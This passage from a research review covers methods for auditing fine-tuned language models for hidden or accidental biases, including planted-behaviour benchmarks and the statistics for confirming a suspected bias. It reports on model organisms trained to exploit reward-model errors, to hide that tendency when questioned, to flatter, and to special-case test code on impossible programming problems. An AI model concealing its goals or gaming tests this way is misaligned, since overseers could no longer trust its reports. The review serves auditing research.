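Their version also compares only the input directions, v, whereas WeightWatch monitors the output directions, u. This could matter a lot in the setting where their version scored lowest, 0.57. The harmful and harmless models in that setting had trained on exactly the same prompts, but one had learned to comply and the other to refuse. Their weight changes might well respond to similar inputs and differ mainly in the outputs, which the comparison ignored.

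The result is still a reason not to skip the conversations and judge a model by its strongest directions alone. TRACE doesn't require running the model, but it needs examples of the problem it is meant to detect. When Bao and colleagues tested it on models with planted backdoors, it scored 0.23, which is worse than guessing. Adding 24 backdoored examples for each base model raised the score to 0.72. To use TRACE, the shop would first have to fine-tune a set of assistants that favour a brand, so it would already have to suspect brand favouritism.

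## How often do these methods find a bias known to be there?

If the shop searched its assistant and found nothing, it couldn't tell whether the assistant had no off-target bias or the search had missed one. Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary fine-tune's biases, so nobody can count how many a method failed to find. Researchers therefore test their methods on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known bias. They give one to people or an auditing agent, without revealing the bias, and count how often these auditors find it.

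Anthropic ran the two main tests of this kind. People searched for the bias in the first, and an auditing agent did so in the second.

### Four teams and 52 planted biases

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 errors in the reward models AI companies use. These errors included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit 47 of the errors, but never demonstrated or rewarded the other five.

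After this training, the model exploited those five more often as well. It also exploited new errors that it had only read about in its prompt. This suggests that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, rather than 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to hide this tendency when questioned.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to work out why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, which was one of the five unrewarded behaviours. It also had to list over 90% of the 52 biases.

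| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data and SAEs | An SAE feature for reward-model errors | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data and SAEs | Prefilling and SAE features | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no SAEs | Prefilling, then searching the data for keywords | 10 |
| 4 | Answers only | Nothing, as the team did not find the cause | More than 70 |

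One researcher on Team 1 found the answer fastest, by giving the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and checking which features the sentence activated. One of these features was also highly active on the invented documents, which revealed the bias. Team 3 began the model's answer with a hidden note about what the model should not mention and let it continue. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team planned to search the data for those words, but it first found an invented document through a made-up name that happened to appear in it.

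Once a team knew about the study, it could ask the model about it directly and get a list of all 52 errors. Team 4 could have done this too, but it never came across the study and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

It is unclear how much the SAEs helped. Marks and colleagues later entered Team 1's sentence into a semantic search, which compares texts by meaning and doesn't use the model under investigation. An invented document came 20th in the results, so Team 1 could have found the answer without an SAE. But when the researchers started from an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unwanted chocolate, SAEs still found relevant features, while semantic search usually failed.

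All three successful teams relied on documents that described the biases explicitly. Only about 450 of the 4.5 million texts did so, but the shop's training replies contain nothing like them, so the result is weak evidence that similar teams could find an accidental bias. Team 4's failure is also hard to interpret, because the teams differed in size and background as well as access.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open replication of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so researchers can now repeat such tests. Diff Mining, for instance, found words related to at least a third of the 52 biases in a Llama version of the model.

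### AuditBench

People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that people also vary in skill. An auditing agent can start each attempt with no memory of the last, so Anthropic used one for AuditBench.

The benchmark has 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery of the user, self-promotion, invented citations about AI safety and a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions. Anthropic planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, training some models on example conversations that showed the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents about a model that had it.

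Anthropic then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on conversations with any confessions edited out. The other was KTO, a form of preference training, which also used confessions as examples of bad answers. With 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of training against confession, there are 56 models.

The auditing agent can always chat with the model, and in most tests it also gets one extra tool. It keeps notes, then submits up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A language model checks whether any of them match. The agent makes 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

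This scoring is generous because a method gets credit even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. A shop that received ten guesses about its assistant would have to test all of them.

#### Which tools helped

In Anthropic's March 2026 summary, the agent succeeded in about 37% of attempts with chat alone and in more than 50% with either of the two best tools. In both tools, a helper model writes many varied inputs. The model under investigation then writes messages as if it were the user in one tool, and continues plain text in the other. Tools that use the model's internals sometimes helped, but less. The best of these was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

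Anthropic later found an error in some of the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The tools with a helper model still did best overall.

In the corrected results, the agent's success also depended heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents and trained not to confess with supervised fine-tuning, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and trained not to confess with KTO. On this second group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. The shop's assistant also learned from examples, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to its case.

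Success rates vary widely around these averages, depending on the behaviour. Chat alone usually reveals flattery, which appears in nearly every answer. Scepticism about AI regulation is harder to find because it only appears when someone discusses specific legislation. On one document-trained model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with SAE features and 14 with activation oracles. It succeeded in 15 when a helper model wrote varied prefills or passages for the target model to continue.

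One model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The agent found this bias in 15 of 16 attempts on a version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on a version trained on conversations. It had the model write user messages, and many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim in its own messages and saw that the answers changed. None of the tools that read the model's internals helped.

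#### When the agent wastes the evidence

Anthropic also told a judge what the planted behaviour was and had it check whether each tool's output contained strong evidence of that behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, which Anthropic calls the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent barely used a tool. When it could have the model continue plain text but had no helper to write the passages, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of its attempts. It succeeded only about 15% of the time in finding the behaviours that the version with the helper reliably revealed.

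Other tools distracted the agent. Petri, an open-source auditing agent, provided summaries of 50 conversations with the model. Agents that read these summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it, and half of them used their questions to follow up Petri's suggestions. On the document-trained models that also had supervised training against confessing, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points. Steering the model towards honesty lowered it by 11 points, partly because steered models often confessed to problems they didn't have.

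Agents also misinterpreted good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only worked for the given tests. The SAE showed features for programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents reported it as sycophancy.

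The same could happen at the shop. Even if Diff Mining put the brand's name on a list of 100 suspicious tokens, an agent might never ask for a kettle.

### A better way to steer towards honesty

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, April 2026) describes a modified form of honesty steering that did much better than Anthropic's tool on part of AuditBench. Anthropic's tool added the same vector at every token, whereas the modified form changes activations only at tokens where they look dishonest.

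To find the right direction, the researchers collected honest and dishonest answers from the original Llama model in 50 scenarios where it had made a mistake. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two sets of activations. This gave them a direction v, of length 1, and a threshold m. For each token, they measure how far its activation extends along v and call the result ρ. If ρ is below m, one version of the method adds

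2α(m − ρ)v

At α = 1, this moves the activation to the same distance on the other side of the threshold. For example, if m is 1 and ρ is −1, the new value is 3. Higher values of α move it further. Another version moves every token below the threshold to the same fixed value.

The auditing agent found the hidden behaviour in about 83–91% of attempts with these tools, compared with 35–39% using Anthropic's honesty-steering tool and 42–44% without steering.

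But Herbster and colleagues tested only the document-trained Llama models, which make up half of AuditBench. Those models were trained on descriptions of their own behaviour, so making them more honest could lead them to describe it accurately. The shop's assistant was trained only on example replies and may not be able to describe its preference, however honest it is. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because these baselines show a smaller loss from Anthropic's tool than the 11 points in its corrected results.

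### A planted brand preference

*Distill to Detect* includes the planted bias closest to the shop's problem. The researchers made a small Llama model favour the soft drink Fanta when asked about related preferences, while almost never mentioning it elsewhere. They ran two auditing agents 30 times each without telling them about Fanta. AuditBench's agent found the preference in 17% of runs. Petri found it in 33%, even though the researchers had told it to look for some kind of preference.

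*Distill to Detect* trains a short prefix to imitate the suspect model. The prefix is too small to reproduce every difference from the base model, so it mainly captures the strongest consistent one. With this prefix, the detection rate rose to 67% for AuditBench's agent and 100% for Petri. For a model with a planted preference for owls, the rate rose from 13% to 30% for AuditBench's agent and from 37% to 70% for Petri.

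Repeating an audit improves the odds with fewer resources. If each session has a 17% chance of finding the preference, five independent sessions have a 61% chance of finding it at least once. But the other sessions might produce reports of different preferences, and an investigator who didn't already know about Fanta would have to test them all.

The prefix may also work less well on the shop's assistant. The researchers planted the preference by training the model to imitate a copy of itself with a biased system prompt. A trained prefix affects a model much as a system prompt does, and they think this similarity helped. When they used LoRA instead to imitate the suspect model, Petri detected the Fanta preference in at most 47% of sessions. The shop's bias came from training on short replies, so a prefix might not match it as closely.

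### Do planted biases resemble accidental ones?

These detection rates are useful to the shop only if planted biases are about as hard to find as accidental ones. There are reasons to expect planted biases to be either easier or harder to find.

#### Uniform training data

Researchers usually plant a bias with thousands of examples about one subject, while an accidental bias might come from a slight tendency spread across varied data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data makes a planted bias harder to read from the activations.

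Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to build 61 small models, each with one of three planted behaviours: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. For the most realistic method, they repeated part of the original preference training of OLMo, a model with public training data, after changing or adding some examples. For instance, they planted the preference for Italian food by rewriting existing examples about food.

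A stronger behaviour is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training to make the versions of each behaviour similarly strong. Nearly all the versions showed the behaviour at a rate within 6 percentage points of the realistic version's rate. The models rarely showed the behaviour in unrelated conversations, with an average rate of 0.14%.

Even so, methods that read activations did much better on some versions than on others. The realistic versions were often among the hardest to read, and models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers were usually harder still. The order of difficulty among the other training methods changed with the behaviour, the detection method and the base model.

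This supports the objection that ordinary model organisms can be too easy, at least for methods that read activations. But all these models had only about a billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately chose behaviours that were hard to notice in ordinary answers. The results are therefore weak evidence about how realistic training would affect a search based on answers.

Crude training can also make a planted bias harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studied 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. The training answers were only "yes" or "no", and one model gave no reasons for its decision even when asked for them. Wang, Bau and Wallace restored much of the models' general ability by retraining them with direct preference optimization. Logit lens results tended to improve most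 on the models that had recovered the most ability.

A similar pattern appeared in 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The better a model did on a general knowledge test, the more easily the logit lens revealed its planted behaviour, with a correlation of 0.76. These are only correlations, but they suggest that detection rates on damaged models could be too low for some methods. Subtracting a fixed amount from published success rates therefore can't correct for unrealistic training.

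Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend bringing a model organism closer to its base model by averaging the weights:

new weights = (1 − q) × base weights + q × organism weights

Here q is between 0 and 1. Lower values undo more of the accidental damage, but also more of the planted behaviour.

#### Training to conceal

Anthropic trained the AuditBench models to deny their hidden behaviour. This should make them harder to audit than the shop's assistant, which was not trained to deny favouring a brand when a customer asks.

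But this probably matters less than it seems, because the conversation-trained models rarely disclosed their behaviour even before they were trained to deny it. Researchers can also avoid the problem by leaving out the concealment training, as Anthropic did in another blind auditing game with three models it had trained to sabotage its work.

A planted behaviour may also be too weak to detect. Kane and colleagues checked 13 models from AuditBench's second set, which is based on Qwen3-14B, and found that only 7 showed their planted behaviour clearly enough for a test specified in advance. The Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman had the same problem. A benchmark should therefore measure how often the behaviour appears before counting a miss as the method's failure.

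#### True findings that count as wrong

Training a model organism can cause side effects besides the planted behaviour. Someone checking a model for off-target biases would want a method to find these, but a benchmark that accepts only the planted behaviour gives no credit for them.

After the first AuditBench experiments, Anthropic had a language model search 11,060 of the auditing agent's transcripts for behaviours that nobody had planted. In 20.3% of the transcripts, the model under investigation finished its answer and then wrote an imaginary reply from the user. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO.

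The cause was a mistake in the training data. On average, 11.2% of the KTO examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. After Anthropic corrected the data and retrained the models, the share of answers with an imaginary reply fell from 66.3% to 0.6% in a separate test of the worst-affected model. The remaining cases were classifier errors.

Anthropic then compared the answers and activations of three of the retrained models with those of their base model. It found other side effects, including invented facts, digressions and occasional inappropriate content. It considered these typical of narrow fine-tuning and did not try to remove them all.

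One solution is to add the behaviour only when a trigger is present, without training the model, as Google DeepMind did with its secret instructions. Any difference that a method reports on other prompts is then a false positive. But this doesn't change the weights, so it can't be used to test methods that examine them. It also provides little evidence about the diffuse changes that real fine-tuning causes.

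Another solution is to give credit for any reported difference that also appears on new prompts. Suppose one agent reports a planted brand preference and nine false behaviours, while another misses the preference but reports three real side effects. AuditBench's scoring would count only the first agent as successful. Checking every report would show that the second was more reliable.

This score measures how many of a method's findings are true, but not how many biases the method misses. It could also reward an agent for reporting the same obvious change in answer length every time. Planted biases are still useful for measuring misses, so a good benchmark would report both scores.

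### What a test with natural side effects would need

A more realistic benchmark would use ordinary fine-tunes, each supplied with its base model, its training data and a statement of the intended change. The difficult part would be establishing which off-target biases each fine-tuned model actually has.

The imaginary user replies in AuditBench are a good example of what to include in a test set of known biases. Anthropic measured the behaviour, traced it to particular training examples and showed that it almost disappeared after retraining without them. Doing the same for every suspected side effect would be expensive because each needs its own retraining run.

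Existing work could provide a start, such as Ye and colleagues' collection of datasets with surprising side effects. Kane and colleagues tested their method on behaviours that others had found in released models, including the tendency of Gemma 3 27B to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Their method distinguished Gemma from two models without this tendency, but the experiment did not show which stage of Gemma's training had caused it.

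The benchmark should include small shifts, such as a rise in brand mentions from 2.5% to 6%, as well as behaviours that appear in almost every relevant answer. It would also need models fine-tuned on neutral data, to show how often a method reports a side effect that isn't there. Some of the models should stay secret until the final test so that researchers can't adjust their tools to suit known answers.

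Even a careful answer key would be incomplete, but comparing independent searches can show roughly how many side effects are missing. Suppose one search confirms 20 side effects and another confirms 15, with 10 in common. Together they found 25. The second search found half of the first's 20, so if it also found half of all the side effects, the total would be 30 and five would still be missing. The true number is probably higher, because different methods tend to find the same obvious side effects.

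## How can a real bias be told from noise?

These search methods all produce candidate biases, some of which will be due to chance. Suppose a comparison of answers gives the shop 50 hypotheses about how its assistant has changed. One is that the assistant names a particular brand more often. The base model named it in 10 of 400 answers (2.5%) and the fine-tuned model in 24 of 400 (6%).

Several kinds of noise could produce a gap between the models' answers. The models sample their words randomly, the prompts may be unrepresentative, and an LLM judge can misread answers. If 50 hypotheses are tested, one may look good by luck. Even if the assistant really has changed, the change may be specific to one training run. Each problem needs its own control. Methods that use activations add other errors, such as crosscoder features that wrongly appear to be new in the fine-tuned model, but any bias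 these methods suggest still has to be tested on the models' answers in the same way.

### Chance in the sampled answers

A two-proportion z-test compares the gap with the variation that random sampling would cause. If both models had the same true rate, the best estimate of it would be 34 out of 800, or 4.25%. The standard error of the gap is then

√(0.0425 × 0.9575 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.0143

and z = (0.06 − 0.025) / 0.0143 ≈ 2.45. Two models with equal rates would show a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 1.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.014). For a single hypothesis that the shop had chosen in advance, this would be fairly good evidence.

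The size of the shift is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 6.3 percentage points. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many answers.

A count of zero is also uncertain. If a model shows a behaviour at a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no cases in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if the base model had never named the brand in 400 answers, its true rate could still be as high as 0.75%. The shop would need about 3,000 answers without the brand to lower that limit to 0.1%. This matters for any claim that fine-tuning created a behaviour, because the base model may already have shown it rarely.

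### The choice of prompts

The z-test treats every answer as a separate piece of evidence. That is reasonable if the 400 answers respond to 400 different questions, but not if the shop asked 20 questions 20 times each. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise from sampling answers to a given question from the noise of having only some of the possible questions. For n questions with k answers each, the variance of the average is

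(variance between questions + variance within questions / k) / n

Suppose a fifth of customers' questions are about kettles, and the fine-tuned model names the brand in 30% of its answers to those and never elsewhere, so its overall rate is 6%. With 400 different questions, the standard error of this rate is 1.2 percentage points. With 20 questions asked 20 times each, it is 2.9 points, because the 20 might by chance include two kettle questions or seven. Asking the same 20 questions 200 times each takes ten times as many answers but only reduces the standard error to 2.7 points.

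Asking many different questions, and giving both models the same ones, reduces the noise that comes from the choice of questions. If the sample contains too many kettle questions, both models will name the brand more often, and part of the error cancels when the shop subtracts one rate from the other. Suppose the base model names the brand in 12.5% of answers about kettles. With 20 answers to each of 20 questions, sharing the questions cuts the standard error of the shift from 3.2 percentage points to 2.0. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller in favourable cases.

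Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that studies of emergent misalignment typically use only from fewer than ten to about fifty questions, so the reported rates depend heavily on which questions are chosen. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. For each fine-tuned model, they remove the items that match the subject of its training data, and they don't report a behaviour if fewer than 100 of its items remain.

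### Errors by the judge

A text search can count mentions of a brand, but deciding whether an answer recommends the brand requires a judge, and judges make mistakes. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, on 320 answers that people had labelled without knowing which experimental condition each came from. The judge flagged 85.1% of the answers that people considered misaligned (its sensitivity) and cleared 98.9% of the others (its specificity).

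These two numbers determine how the judge distorts a rate:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

With this judge's error rates, true rates of 2.5% and 6% would appear as 3.2% and 6.1%, which shrinks the shift from 3.5 points to 2.9. So a judge that has the same error rates on both models will tend to make a bias harder to detect.

The judge can create a false difference only if its error rates differ between the two models. Suppose both models recommend the brand in 2.5% of answers, but the judge is less accurate on terse answers, and its specificity on the fine-tuned model's replies drops to 96%. The measured rates are then 3.2% and 6.0%, almost the same as with the real bias, and collecting more answers would make the false difference more convincing.

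The best control is to have people label a blinded sample of answers from each model and to calculate the judge's errors for each model separately. A second judge also helps. Domingues and colleagues use gpt-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which come from different companies. They calculate the shift according to each judge and average the two, because a score of 40 from one judge may not mean the same as a 40 from the other. They measure coherence and refusals separately, so that they don't mistake a broken answer for a misaligned one.

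When a judge gives scores, the choice of cutoff can affect the result. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reclassified the same set of judge scores using five cutoffs, from 20 to 40 on a 100-point scale. The direction of the effect was consistent, with misalignment falling in at least 96% of the 75 runs at every cutoff. But the size of the effect depended a lot on this arbitrary choice, as the average fall was 1.6 percentage points at a cutoff of 20 and 6.7 at 40.

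### Testing many hypotheses

The shop tested 50 hypotheses, so the brand's p-value of 0.014 is weaker evidence than it would be if the shop had tested only the brand. If all 50 hypotheses were false and the tests were independent, there would be about a 51% chance of at least one p-value of 0.014 or lower.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this by limiting the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
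2. Compare the p-value in position i with (i/m) × q, where q is the acceptable false discovery rate.
3. Find the last position at which the p-value is at or below its threshold, and accept that hypothesis and all those before it.

With 50 hypotheses and q = 5%, the thresholds are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on up to 0.05. If the brand has the smallest p-value, its threshold is 0.001, and its p-value of 0.014 is far too large. The procedure could still accept it, but only if at least 15 hypotheses in total had similarly small p-values, which would rarely happen by chance alone. Otherwise, the shop can't yet count the brand as a finding, though it hasn't shown that the hypothesis is false.

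Correcting for 50 tests may not be enough if a language model wrote the hypotheses after reading the same 800 answers used to test them. The model had already picked the most striking patterns from among many others, so testing them on those answers will make the hypotheses look better supported than they are.

So the shop writes down the brand and the counting rule, then collects 1,000 new answers from each model, using new questions. The base model names the brand in 25 answers and the fine-tuned model in 60. The rates are the same as before, but z is now about 3.9 and p about 0.0001. The shop is testing only one hypothesis this time, so it needs a p-value below 0.05, though the result would also pass the 0.001 threshold. The confidence interval for the shift is 1.7 to 5.3 points. The second estimate is often smaller than the first, because a hypothesis is more likely to attract attention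 when chance has exaggerated the effect.

Narrowing the list first also saves work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.5% to 6%, the shop needs about 520 answers from each model if it tests one hypothesis, and about 1,130 if the p-value must be below 0.001.

### A search with the tests built in

Pope and colleagues combine discovery and validation in one automated procedure:

1. They sort prompts into groups with related meanings. One prompt bank has 135 ready-made groups of statements about personality and values. Another has 50 groups of sentence openings from Wikipedia, and a third has 15 groups of questions about common misconceptions.
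2. Both models answer the prompts. Within each group, some prompts go into a discovery set and the rest into a test set. All answers to one prompt stay in the same set, so near-identical answers can't end up in both.
3. GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model in the discovery set and writes one hypothesis about how the models differ.
4. A cheaper model, the discriminator, receives the hypothesis and one answer from the test set, without being told which model wrote it. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the hypothesis's description of the base model. It does this for between 80 and 400 answers per hypothesis, half from each model.
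5. A Mann–Whitney test checks whether the base model's answers tend to get higher scores. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then limits the false discovery rate to 5% within each prompt bank.

The Mann–Whitney test compares every base answer with every answer from the modified model. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the base answer has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Suppose three base answers score 80, 60 and 55, and three answers from the modified model score 70, 40 and 30. The base answer scores higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. A useless hypothesis would give an AUC of about 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so a discriminator that gives every answer a score between 40 and 60 can still produce a high AUC.

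The discriminator isn't given the identity of the model that wrote an answer, so its random errors mostly make the method miss real differences. This may be why the number of validated hypotheses depended on which discriminator Pope and colleagues used. For a model with edited facts, an average of 29 hypotheses per prompt bank passed validation with Qwen3-Next as the discriminator, but only 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 17 with GPT-5-nano. With all three, the method found the most differences after reasoning distillation and the fewest after unlearning.

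#### Recovering prompted personas

To test the method on known differences, Pope and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a copy instructed to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Buddhist, a narcissist or someone interested in music. They tried 36 personas, four times each, and looked for each persona using only prompts written for the other 35. The method identified the persona in every run, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced a hypothesis that matched it.

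Some personas were much harder to recover than others. Prompts about other subjects revealed a wish to influence the world 88% of the time, but opposition to LGBTQ rights only 10% of the time, probably because the model tended to avoid expressing it. A language model judged which hypotheses matched the persona. On a sample of 60, it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

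Detecting a persona that a model was instructed to adopt is easier than finding a side effect of fine-tuning, because the instruction can affect nearly every answer. The average AUC was 0.94, far higher than for any of the real interventions.

#### Three real interventions

Pope and colleagues then examined three modified models: a Llama 3.1 model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 (distillation), the Llama 3 model with edited facts, and the Llama 2 model trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses passed on each prompt bank, averaged over three runs.

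| Intervention | Personality and values (of 135) | Sentence openings (of 50) | Misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Distillation changed the model most. As expected, the model began to reason step by step. It also more often described itself as an AI, supported human oversight and rejected deception. Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked up these habits from DeepSeek's training on human feedback. A conventional yes-or-no test would have missed some of the changes. On statements expressing narcissism, the probability of agreement rose by only 4 percentage points, but one hypothesis distinguished the two models with an AUC of 0.90. The original model bluntly endorsed or rejected the statements, while the distilled one analysed what they meant.

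Knowledge editing caused the drift towards Albania and the Soviet Union described earlier. The effect described by the hypothesis about entertainers turning into political figures was strong on the hypothesis's own group of sentence openings (AUC 0.88) but weak on others (0.56). The number of validated hypotheses about personality and values also varied considerably between runs, averaging 41 with a standard deviation of 12.

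The zero result for unlearning suggests that the test produces few false alarms. An uncorrected 5% threshold would have let through about seven of the 135 hypotheses even if the two models had been identical. The test was also at its most sensitive for unlearning, where the discriminator judged 400 answers per hypothesis, compared with 120 for distillation. The ten hypotheses that passed on sentence openings had an average AUC of 0.59, which indicates a reliable but slight difference, and none of them mentioned Harry Potter.

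The results for misconceptions deserve more caution. That prompt bank has only 817 questions, so Pope and colleagues sampled each one between 20 and 100 times. The Mann–Whitney test assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to the same question tend to be similar, so the p-values may be too small.

#### What a validated hypothesis means

A hypothesis that passes this procedure helps to tell the models apart, but Pope and colleagues warn that it may not correctly explain why they differ. In the persona experiment, for example, nearly all the hypotheses passed, including many that didn't identify the persona. The ones that missed it still had an average AUC of 0.90, usually because they described a related but vaguer trait.

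A hypothesis can also combine several claims. "Gives shorter answers and recommends one brand more often" would pass easily for the shop's assistant even if the brand preference were imaginary, because the discriminator could recognise the short answers. The shop should test each claim separately.

The brand claim alone would probably fail validation at these sample sizes. If the discriminator scored answers only by whether they named the brand, a shift from 2.5% to 6% would give an AUC of 0.5175. The weakest hypotheses that Pope and colleagues validated had an AUC of about 0.57. Their method costs only about nine cents per hypothesis and is good at finding differences that affect many answers, but a rare preference needs a direct count on a larger sample.

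### Checking results as they arrive

The z-test requires the shop to decide in advance how many answers to collect. If the shop instead checked after every hundred answers and stopped as soon as p fell below 0.05, each check would add another chance of a false alarm, so the real error rate would be higher than 5%.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a sequential test that avoids this problem. It works like a series of bets that the two models differ, starting with a stake of 1. Both models answer each prompt, and a scoring function rates their answers from 0 to 1. If the base model's answer gets b and the fine-tuned model's gets b′, the stake is multiplied by

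1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)

Here φ is a small neural network that has learned from earlier answers which scores are more typical of the base model. If the models behave identically, b and b′ are equally likely to be either way round, so the multiplier averages 1 and no betting strategy makes a profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The investigator can therefore check after every answer and report a shift as soon as the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

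For the shop, suppose φ is 0.2 for an answer without the brand and −0.2 for one with it. The stake is multiplied by 1.4 when only the fine-tuned model names the brand, by 0.6 when only the base model does, and by 1 otherwise. In 500 pairs of answers, the first case should happen about 29 times and the second about 12. The final stake would be 1.4²⁹ × 0.6¹² ≈ 38, which is enough to report a shift. A real test would probably need more answers because it has to learn φ during the test.

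Richter and colleagues also prove that, given enough answers, the test will detect any real shift in the scores, provided that φ learns well enough. In their experiments, this usually took hundreds or a few thousand answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral chat models on unsafe answers and tested for changes in toxicity. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

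They also compared their sequential test with the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, repeated after every 25 answers. The standard test gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models, while the sequential test gave them in 4.2% of runs for one model and in none for the others. Each model had only 24 runs, so the difference is between two false alarms and one or none. The mathematical guarantee is a much better reason than these results to prefer the sequential test.

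Richter and colleagues found a real off-target bias when they fine-tuned Llama 3 on five mixtures of ordinary tasks. The model's average toxicity rose each time. The most toxic of the five versions was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was even more toxic than a version they had deliberately trained to refuse less.

But the test could detect this only because Richter and colleagues had already decided to measure toxicity. It needs a named behaviour and a way to score it, so it is a tool for confirming a bias that another method has suggested. It is also poorly suited to behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. Random scoring errors are less of a problem. When they added noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more answers but eventually detected about as many of the altered models as before.

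#### Ignoring trivial shifts

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If the shop collected 100,000 answers from each model and the brand's share rose from 2.5% to 2.7%, z would be about 2.8. The shift would almost certainly be real, but it would add only two mentions per 1,000 answers.

Richter and colleagues divide each multiplier by exp(ε), where ε is the largest shift the investigator is willing to ignore. In one toxicity test, they set ε to the shift caused by changing only the original model's sampling settings, such as temperature. All five models trained on ordinary tasks still differed by more than ε.

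ε is hard to translate into something a customer would notice, because it measures the distance between two distributions of scores as represented by a neural network. In a case study, estimates of this distance also kept growing as the researchers used more data. The shop could more easily decide in advance to ignore shifts smaller than one percentage point, then check whether the whole confidence interval is above that threshold. Its second test, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.3 points, meets this standard.

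### One training run or the whole recipe?

The second test shows that this particular assistant has the bias, but not that fine-tuning on the shop's replies generally produces it, because training is also partly random. A number called the seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the LoRA matrices, so a different seed gives a slightly different model. Collecting more answers from the existing assistant wouldn't show whether models trained with other seeds would have the bias too.

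Most research on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, used a single released copy, so its conclusions applied to that copy and not necessarily to the procedure that created it. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 new copies with different seeds so that researchers could distinguish findings about one copy from findings about the procedure.

The random seed affects some behaviours more than others. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured accuracy over five seeds. The standard deviation was about 3.6 percentage points on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, but less than 0.3 points on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing.

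Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied a case closer to the shop's in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two open models with three seeds each and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a higher estimate after seeing a high number. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another, although the training data and settings were the same. Averaging over the seeds gave more stable estimates. The averages correlated at 0.49 and 0.59 with the biases of the publicly released versions of the same models. Those correlations are only moderate, but the released versions had been trained with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

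In other cases, the seed affects the size of a side effect but not whether it occurs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five versions of each model on each dataset, changing only the seed. Every version became substantially more harmful than its base model. The largest gap between seeds was in a small Llama model, which had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. A single run would have been enough to detect the increase in harmfulness, but not to compare two datasets whose effects differed by a few hundredths.

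#### How the shop could check

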